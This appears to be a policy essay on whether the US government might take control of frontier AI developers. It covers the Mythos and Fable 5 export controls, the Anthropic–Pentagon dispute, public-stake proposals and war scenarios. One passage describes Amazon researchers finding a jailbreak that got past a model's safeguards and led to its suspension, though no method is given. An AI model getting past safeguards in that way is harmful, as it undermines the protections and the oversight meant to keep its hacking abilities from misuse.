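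That is evidence for the runway, but it also weakens the case for a state crash program. The 2020 argument assumed that private companies couldn't afford a sprint to AGI, so a government would have to pay for it. If companies are already sprinting with private money, another $120 billion from the Treasury would add less. A government could still offer things that investors can't, such as an order to pool the chips and researchers of several rivals, or secrecy backed by criminal law. The roadmap that would have justified a huge public budget in 2020 would now be a better argument for a merger, if officials thought a merger would speed up the work rather than disrupt it.

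The argument rests on reasoning about incentives and very few cases. Governments can also misread the signs. The Pentagon spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, pursuing something like AGI. Levin and Maas think it had only a very primitive understanding of what AGI would involve and wrongly judged that it was already on the runway. They also acknowledge that there may be no runway, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. Governments would then get no warning from a roadmap, because none would have appeared.

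The most convincing sign in Washington would be a budget request on the scale of Apollo, or an order to pool the developers' computers. Neither has become public. In June 2026 the government barred all foreigners from two American models, which resembles the sixth sign, but it gave hacking as the reason.

### How officials came to see the power of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks without human help. According to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic claimed the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them nearly three decades old. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to 12 American technology and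 financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their systems before attackers acquired similar tools.

Anthropic worked with the security agencies on the release, so this time the government got involved without being surprised by a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely out of concern for the financial system.

Trust between the administration and Anthropic broke down over who else could use the model. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Officials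 nevertheless threatened export controls and imposed them a couple of weeks later, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency controls before Anthropic's next release.

During the same weeks, the White House was rewriting its executive order on frontier AI. PBS reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a milder version on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary review of up to 30 days would cover only those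 models and take place before developers shared them with other trusted partners. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license for new models.

### Three days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

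Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the subject came up by chance on a call with the White House about something else. But a source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

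The next day, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to a person familiar with the company. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including noncitizens living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review noted that this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

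The government gave several reasons. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. In a Politico account relayed by IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of pleading. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos also played a part. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access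 in their conversations, and the evidence for the suspicion has not become public.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave the company's objections that evening. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day with weaker models. The company argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to other models would stop all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

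Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that each could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests while trying to get its own product back on sale, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. If the results are right, the jailbreak itself exposed very little.

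The officials feared what the model could do without its safeguards. Nolan reported that one official told Axios other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level of Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. The jailbreak therefore prompted the directive, but the capability of Mythos was a large part of the reason for it. The administration's long quarrel with Anthropic probably also made agreement harder, and the two influences are difficult to separate in a single case. OpenAI had no such quarrel, yet later in June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers when the government asked.

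### What the government gained

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The government restored some American organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

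In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of promises also included giving officials early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a substantial amount of computing power to test them.

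The binding order came three days after launch and one day after Jassy's call. The Commerce Department could act that quickly because it used an existing power, although lawyers disagreed about how well that power fits AI models. But officials had known since April what Mythos could do and had been considering export controls for weeks, so about two months passed between when they first saw the jump and when they issued the order.

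The directive restricted access to two finished models. It did not give the government Anthropic's weights, its computers or any say over what the company trained next, and nobody proposed combining Anthropic with another developer. Anthropic's American employees could still use Mythos 5 to build its successor. The ban on foreign staff was the only part that affected work inside the company. A longer ban could have badly hurt Anthropic's research, but it would not have put any official in charge of it.

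The state still gained a lot of influence. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any mandatory license under his executive order, his Commerce secretary imposed controls that amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had promised the government early access to its models, and OpenAI had complied with a government request without being ordered to. This looks like the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted.

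Politicians abroad drew a different lesson from the shutdown, that their countries relied on AI they didn't control. The member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5 when an order from Washington cut them off overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. For a country without a frontier developer, the shutdown was itself a visible shock. A government that wants its own supply of AI has a motive to fund or combine its national companies, though so far the response has been mostly speeches.

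### A jump that nobody outside can see

Sputnik and Fable 5 both came to light through people outside the organizations that built them. Radio amateurs could hear the satellite, and Amazon could test the model because Anthropic was selling it. The most important jump in AI may give outsiders no such opportunity, because it could be a system that automates AI research. The company that builds it would have good reason to use it on its own next model before offering it to anyone else. The first effects would be more experiments per week and cheaper training runs. Outsiders would notice only later, when the next product was better, and might not guess why.

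The warning would then come too late for officials who rely on public events. Suppose a developer uses an AIR-10 system, one that speeds up algorithmic research tenfold, for four months before releasing it, and gives the government its 30 days' notice. Officials would learn of the system after about three months. By then the company would have made as much algorithmic progress as it used to make in thirty months.

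Officials do have some means of looking inside, but each has a gap:

- Under the June order, developers can ask the government to assess models that are still under development. This is voluntary, and the test measures only hacking. A model that is very good at AI research will probably also write excellent code and find flaws in it, so the test might catch such a system indirectly. But a company that never shares the model outside has no release date from which to count the 30 days.
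- Anthropic's promise of early access has the same limit, because it applies to testing before broad release.
- California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This comes closest to what officials would need, but the companies write the assessments themselves, and a report on risk need not say how fast research is moving.
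- Under the White House accord, the outside auditors' findings go to the companies' own boards, and officials have no guarantee of seeing them in time.
- Employees talk, and their worries about internal models reached the press in November. Such rumors can alert the government, but they give it little on which to base an order.

The state could also step in without a public demonstration. Physicists warned President Franklin Roosevelt privately in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the government eventually built one in secret. Anthropic's early work with the security agencies on Mythos Preview served as a similar warning. But it depended on the company's willingness to talk, and the directive may have made other companies less willing. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in June that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the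 government about future models. Anthropic responded to the directive by promising more access, but it was trying to get two products back on the market. A company with a powerful research system and nothing to sell yet would be under less pressure to disclose the system.

The objection therefore holds under present arrangements, but Congress could answer much of it with a law requiring developers to tell the government when they start using a new model internally, and to report regularly how much it speeds up their research. Without such a duty, the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would be of little use against a model the government doesn't know about.

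## Could money, jobs or a quarrel over military use bring the state in?

A contract dispute led the US government to threaten in February 2026 to force Anthropic to supply the military on the government's terms. In June, anger about jobs and wealth led the president to suggest that the public should become a partner in the leading AI companies. Both happened before the break-ins of that summer became known, so governments don't need an AI accident to start asking who controls a developer. A financial crash could also lead the state to intervene, as the 2008 crash did in American housing and insurance.

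### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence work and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

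That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to block those requests.

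The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. A commander would understandably object to that. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, raised a similar objection after Lin ruled against the government. Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

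On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to drop the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

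At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the risk designation and said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He issued the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

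The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. MeriTalk reported that on August 27 she permanently blocked the designation before her, ruling that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond first. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, the war with Iran.

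The same court upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

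The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while the rest of the government may use it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive. As of early December, the court had not announced a decision.

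### Why the Pentagon changed suppliers

Hegseth had threatened both to compel Anthropic and to stop buying from it. Lin pointed out that the two threats make little sense together as security policy, since a company can't be both essential to national defense and too dangerous to use. They make more sense as bargaining, because either outcome would hurt Anthropic. When the company refused, officials chose to replace it. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

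Seizing Anthropic would have gained the military little. Claude was already running on the military's systems, and the military lacked only permission under the contract. Those systems also couldn't improve Claude, because each advance requires training a new model. If the military had kept Claude against Anthropic's wishes, the model would have fallen behind its competitors unless Anthropic's researchers developed new versions for the government. A government can order a company to deliver an existing product, but it would struggle to make unwilling researchers develop a better one.

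The government can replace a developer only while several others can do the job. In April, while the government and Anthropic were in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The piece also relayed a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. Officials plainly wanted the best system, even from a company they had blacklisted. Anthropic was willing to share Mythos, so the government never had to decide what to do about a refusal. If a developer had a system that no competitor could match and kept it from the military, the government would be much more likely to compel the developer to provide it.

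The quarrel could also have reduced the number of frontier developers without a takeover. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both work for the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic, it could have lost the computers it uses to train its models. Lin found that the law did not allow so broad a ban, and the September ruling upheld only Anthropic's exclusion from defense work. For about a month, though, Anthropic's survival depended partly on whether its suppliers took the announcement literally.

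Blacklisting can also put pressure on other companies. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the decision stands, a president who wants a developer to cooperate can threaten its business with defense contractors, which is much simpler than taking it over. Congress may restrict this power, since a defense bill before it in July would prohibit such designations when a domestic company merely declines contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

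### Anger about jobs and the offer of shares

Technology companies cut more than 142,000 jobs between January and early June 2026, and several cited AI investment as the reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 percent from its 2024 peak. Alex Karp, who runs the software contractor Palantir, said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

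Governments have taken over failing employers to keep people in work, as Britain did with the carmaker British Leyland in 1975. That reason doesn't apply well to AI developers, which employ few people compared with the number who may lose work to their products. Most of those at risk work for other companies, so owning OpenAI would protect their jobs only if the government also restricted what OpenAI sells. Ownership could, however, give the public a share of the profits, and most of the ownership proposals in 2026 were about money.

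Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, distribute dividends, and have votes and board seats. Sanders wrote that the government could then block decisions that might harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

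Trump told reporters on June 5 that "pieces could be given to the American public". His officials and AI executives discussed having companies give up shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to households, according to Ma's account of reporting by the news site NOTUS. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. According to press reports, OpenAI had a 5 percent stake in mind.

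The administration already had a model for such a deal in Intel. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that the chipmaker's chief executive resign. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The government paid with grants it had already promised Intel, so it didn't need new money from Congress. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel stopped owning a majority of its chip-making business, which gave the company a reason not to sell its factories.

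The administration has also tried the golden share that Kim proposed for AI. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a share that carried vetoes but no claim on profits. Thierer noted in his R Street Institute article that the administration used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The government had less say at Intel, though it owned almost a tenth of the company.

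| Arrangement | What the government would hold or holds | Control over the company | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats | Enough to block many decisions, and to direct the company if a few other shareholders agree | None directly, but a common owner could push for mergers |
| The administration's talks | Shares given voluntarily, with no published size or voting rights | Little if the shares are passive, and a great deal if they carry vetoes | None |
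| OpenAI's reported idea | About 5 percent | Almost none, unless it came with special rights | None |
| Intel, August 2025 | 9.9 percent and no board seat | Little | None |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | One golden share | A veto over plant closures and some other decisions | None |

Only Sanders's bill comes close to hard nationalization, but it would give the fund half the stock, which is just short of a majority. The fund might have less than half the votes in a company like Meta, whose founder holds shares with extra votes. The bill could still change the race between developers. A fund that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little when one took customers from the other, and would bear half the cost when both trained nearly the same model. Its directors would have good reason to suggest a joint project. Sanders's announcement did not require one, however, and a fund meant mainly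 to pay dividends might prefer to let both companies grow.

Trump's version is much easier to carry out. The Intel deal took about two weeks because the company consented and the money was already available. If a developer donates its shares, the government doesn't need any money. Lichtenberg reported that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates the administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies. A similar agreement with an AI developer would be unusual mainly because of the company's importance.

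### What a financial crash could do

In September 2008 the US government took control of three of the country's largest financial companies within ten days. Two of them, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had shareholders but operated under government charters. They owned or guaranteed almost half of American mortgages and were running short of capital as house prices fell. On July 30, Congress had created a new regulator and given it the power to put them into conservatorship, an arrangement in which the regulator runs a company in place of its board and shareholders. The government announced the conservatorships 39 days later, on September 7. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in support, and in return received $1 billion of preferred shares in each and the right to buy 79.9 percent of its common stock for almost nothing.

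AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt, ran out of cash a week later. On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company. AIG's board accepted that evening. The loan relied on an emergency lending power dating from 1932. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that this power did not entitle the Federal Reserve to demand the shares, but he awarded the former owners nothing. An appeals court threw out the ruling two years later, well after the Treasury had sold its last AIG shares.

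These takeovers were fast because Congress had just passed a suitable law for one case and an old law could be stretched to cover the other. The government chose a new chief executive for each of the three companies. But it never merged Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, even though they had the same business and the same regulator. The two did not start issuing a common mortgage security until June 2019, almost 11 years after the takeover.

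Neither legal route would work for an AI developer today. The conservatorship law covers only housing finance, and in 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single failing company. If OpenAI ran out of money, it would normally go to bankruptcy court. The government could try to buy the company there, as it did with General Motors, but the Treasury paid for that rescue from a fund that Congress had approved for banks in 2008. An administration would now need either a new law or money it could legally redirect.

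Officials would also need a reason to step in. In 2008 they acted because they feared the failures would bring down banks and lenders around the world. An AI crash could become that dangerous if lenders had put enough money into data centers. The government would then have to rescue the lenders, but it could do that without owning any AI models.

A failing developer would probably also attract private buyers. In March 2008 JPMorgan agreed over a single weekend to buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank close to collapse, after the Federal Reserve agreed to lend about $29 billion against Bear's assets. Microsoft or Google could similarly buy a bankrupt developer's models and hire its staff, and officials would only have to let the deal go through. Such a merger would reduce the number of frontier developers much faster than a nationalization bill could, and the combined company would be private.

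In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never make lasting profits. Their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to buy them and turn them into public agencies. Research would continue as it does at the national laboratories, and the computers would be run like a public water or electricity supply.

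Staff departures threaten this plan in a way they did not threaten the 2008 takeovers. Fannie Mae's mortgages stayed on its books no matter who worked there, whereas an AI developer depends heavily on a few hundred researchers who can leave. Schneier and Sanders would put those researchers on civil service pay and let dissatisfied ones go elsewhere. The government might then own models that they say would soon be out of date, and lack many of the people who could replace them. This would matter less to Schneier and Sanders than to a general, because they want AI to be useful to the public and regard the pursuit of AGI as harmful. The plan is consistent with those views, but it would probably take two developers out of the frontier race and leave it to Google, Meta and SpaceX.

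Investors have kept backing AI developers so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is nearly as much as the Federal Reserve first offered AIG. The next morning the shares fell most of the way back to their offer price, which shows some nervousness but is not a collapse. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, as Lichtenberg noted, so it needs investors to stay patient for years.

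### Should the public own AI developers?

Supporters of public ownership want people to share in wealth that might otherwise go to a few shareholders. Thierer replies that broad taxes can raise money for the public without making the government an owner. This is a good answer once companies earn large profits, but it is weaker while they report losses and their shares rise in value, because a tax on profits would collect little during those years.

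Senator Sanders also wants a public vote on dangerous decisions. Thierer would rely on general regulation, which has the advantage of covering every company, whether or not the government owns a stake in it. A shareholder with a veto can act faster than Congress, but that helps only if whoever casts the vote understands the danger and wants to prevent it. The administration used its veto at U.S. Steel to keep a plant open, and a president could use one at OpenAI to block a delay the company wanted for safety reasons.

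Opponents worry about innovation. Cheng and Katzke described the loss of competition, and Thierer feared that officials who own part of the industry would protect their favorites. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set U.S. airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, an economist President Jimmy Carter appointed to help reform the board, concluded that it served the existing airlines so faithfully that the government should abolish it. Schneier and Sanders point instead to national laboratories and their contributions to spaceflight and nuclear power. Neither comparison fits AI very well, since the airlines were private companies and the laboratories rarely had to sell a product against private competitors.

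Sacks raised a more serious objection, that a government with its own AI could use it to monitor citizens and control what they read, and in particular could turn it against conservatives. The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence for this, although he was arguing about Sanders's bill. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans because it was a private company, and it might not have refused if Hegseth's colleagues had held half the votes on its board.

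But private ownership did not protect Anthropic very well either. The government owned no shares in the company and still shut it out of defense work, and OpenAI was ready to take its place. Defenders of a public fund could add that its managers need not take orders from the president. Norway's oil fund, for example, decides how to vote its shares in each company without asking ministers. It would be hard to give an American fund the same independence while the president is negotiating over the shares himself.

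Sacks wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass unemployment. His half-joke shows why a small government stake is the most likely outcome. Companies could offer one to head off Sanders's bill, and Trump could promise voters a dividend without managing anything. Opponents of state control would dislike a passive 5 percent stake, but much less than a fund with board seats. Under such a stake, every developer would remain separate and keep control of its own training.

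A small stake might make a later takeover easier, because the government would know the company's finances and could take part in shareholder meetings. The stake alone would not give officials a reason to merge the developers. Governments benefit from having several, as the Pentagon found when it needed a replacement for Claude. A government would give up that choice only if it believed that separate companies were wasting chips and researchers it urgently needed, and neither job losses nor a contract dispute is likely to persuade it of that.

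## Would a war, or the fear of losing one, do it?

A government that fears military defeat may decide that it cannot let six companies train six similar models on chips it needs, though it can still tolerate several AI developers when it is only quarreling with a contractor or worried about jobs. How likely it is to step in depends on the kind of conflict. In a total war, a state devotes most of its economy to fighting for survival, as Britain and the United States did in the Second World War. In a limited war, it fights for narrower aims with part of its forces, and civilian business mostly carries on. In a rivalry without war, such as the present one between the United States and China, both sides arm and compete but do not fight.

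### What war changes

War widens a government's legal powers. US law lets the president, during a war or when one is imminent, place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over a plant whose owner refuses. Judges also become more reluctant to interfere, as the D.C. appeals court was in Anthropic's case during the war with Iran. But in 1952, although the US was fighting a limited war in Korea, the Supreme Court made President Harry Truman give back the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

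The public also tolerates more coercion in wartime. Higgs, who described the ratchet effect, argued that conscription made it easier to justify the other economic controls of the two world wars. Once a government can order young men to risk their lives, an owner's objection to giving up a factory sounds weak. This justification is much less persuasive when only volunteers fight.

Legislatures also approve more spending in wartime. In the Second World War, US military spending reached nearly 40 percent of national income. Half of Anthropic, at its price before its stock market debut, would have cost about 1.6 percent of national income. Congress would be unlikely to approve that in peacetime, but it would be a small part of spending in a total war.

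Finally, war raises the value of concentrating chips and researchers. In peacetime, customers benefit from the choice that competing developers offer, even though those developers duplicate each other's training runs. In a war that better AI might win, that duplication delays the model the military needs. The delay matters only if the war lasts long enough to train a new model, and if a better model would make a military difference.

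### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. The sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, but in mid-May The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 percent of the world's oil supply passes. In November, Trump was still discussing the strait and Iran's nuclear program with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

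The bombing started one day after Trump's order against Anthropic, but the military kept using the company's technology, which the six-month phase-out allowed. According to press reports, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Claude to assess intelligence, suggest targets and simulate battles, partly through Maven, a targeting system from the contractor Palantir.

There is no public evidence that the government forced any AI developer to work on the war or to merge with another. SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in February, but that was a private deal between two of Elon Musk's companies. Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic four days before the first strikes, so officials already had the option in mind, but they didn't use it once the fighting began.

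They had no more to gain from a takeover than during the contract dispute, since the campaign would have been over before a new model finished training. Iran also had no frontier AI of its own. The war therefore shows that heavy military use of AI doesn't by itself lead to a takeover, but it is much weaker evidence about a war against China, which has capable developers and could threaten the supply of chips.

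### A war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips that TSMC manufactures. TSMC also makes some chips in Arizona, but it has depended on Taiwan for much of the packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

A war there would affect AI developers in stages:

1. New chips stop arriving. China would not have to invade or hit a factory, because a blockade would keep the chips in and the fuel and chemicals out. Samsung and Intel could make some replacements, but moving a chip design to another manufacturer usually takes years.
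2. The chips already in data centers become irreplaceable. They also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of them in a year.
3. The government rations computing power. The armed forces want it for intelligence and planning, and banks and power companies for defense against hackers. Officials would probably cut entertainment and advertising first.
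4. Developers compete for what is left. Any company that gets no allocation can keep its staff and its old models, but it can't train a new one.

The president may already be able to ration computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, pointed out that the Defense Production Act lets him control the distribution of materials and facilities essential to national defense. If the government claimed enough computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if every company stayed private. She added that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The order would go mainly to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other owners of data centers, which are far easier to find than model weights.

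#### One project or several?

A chip shortage makes a merger more valuable. Suppose five developers have equal numbers of chips, and each developer's stock doubles every year. If they pooled their chips for one training run, it could be five times as large as any of them could manage alone. With deliveries continuing, a single developer would reach that size by itself in

$$\log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ years.}$$

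If a war stops chip deliveries, pooling developers' existing chips is the only way to train a much larger model. In peacetime, pooling gives only a temporary head start, because a single developer can eventually get as many chips on its own. A long war therefore favors a single project, at least for training. The pool would be less useful than its total number of chips suggests, since the chips would be in data centers scattered across the country and some would run only software written for Google's or Amazon's designs.

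A short war favors keeping developers separate. Training takes months, and merging rival teams would interrupt work that the military needs now. Much of the demand would also be for running existing models, which separate companies can do well. If the enemy can bomb data centers or bribe staff, having several projects keeps one disaster from ending the whole effort. When nobody can buy more chips, better algorithms matter more, so officials might want several teams trying different ideas.

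The government could also combine these arrangements by giving one joint team most of the chips for training and letting the companies keep running their current models. This would end the race between frontier developers without a full merger.

American companies have many more advanced chips than Chinese companies do, so a sudden halt in supply would at first preserve their lead. China would keep making weaker chips at home, and the lead would shrink as American hardware wore out. That would give Washington a reason to use its advantage early.

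Xi warned Trump in May 2026 that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). Relations were calmer by November. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) relayed a Chinese account of Trump saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. If so, the competition that makes officials want a national project also raises the chance of a war that would justify one.

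### Rivalry without war

The fear of losing to China has produced two American plans that invoked the Manhattan Project. The first came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

The proposal was more modest than its name suggested. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating so that those orders would be filled first. It did not ask Congress to buy or merge the companies. The Commission can only advise, so its recommendation did not create a program, and Congress did not enact one.

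Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to build AI systems that help researchers form hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days to show this platform working on at least one scientific problem. In December it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

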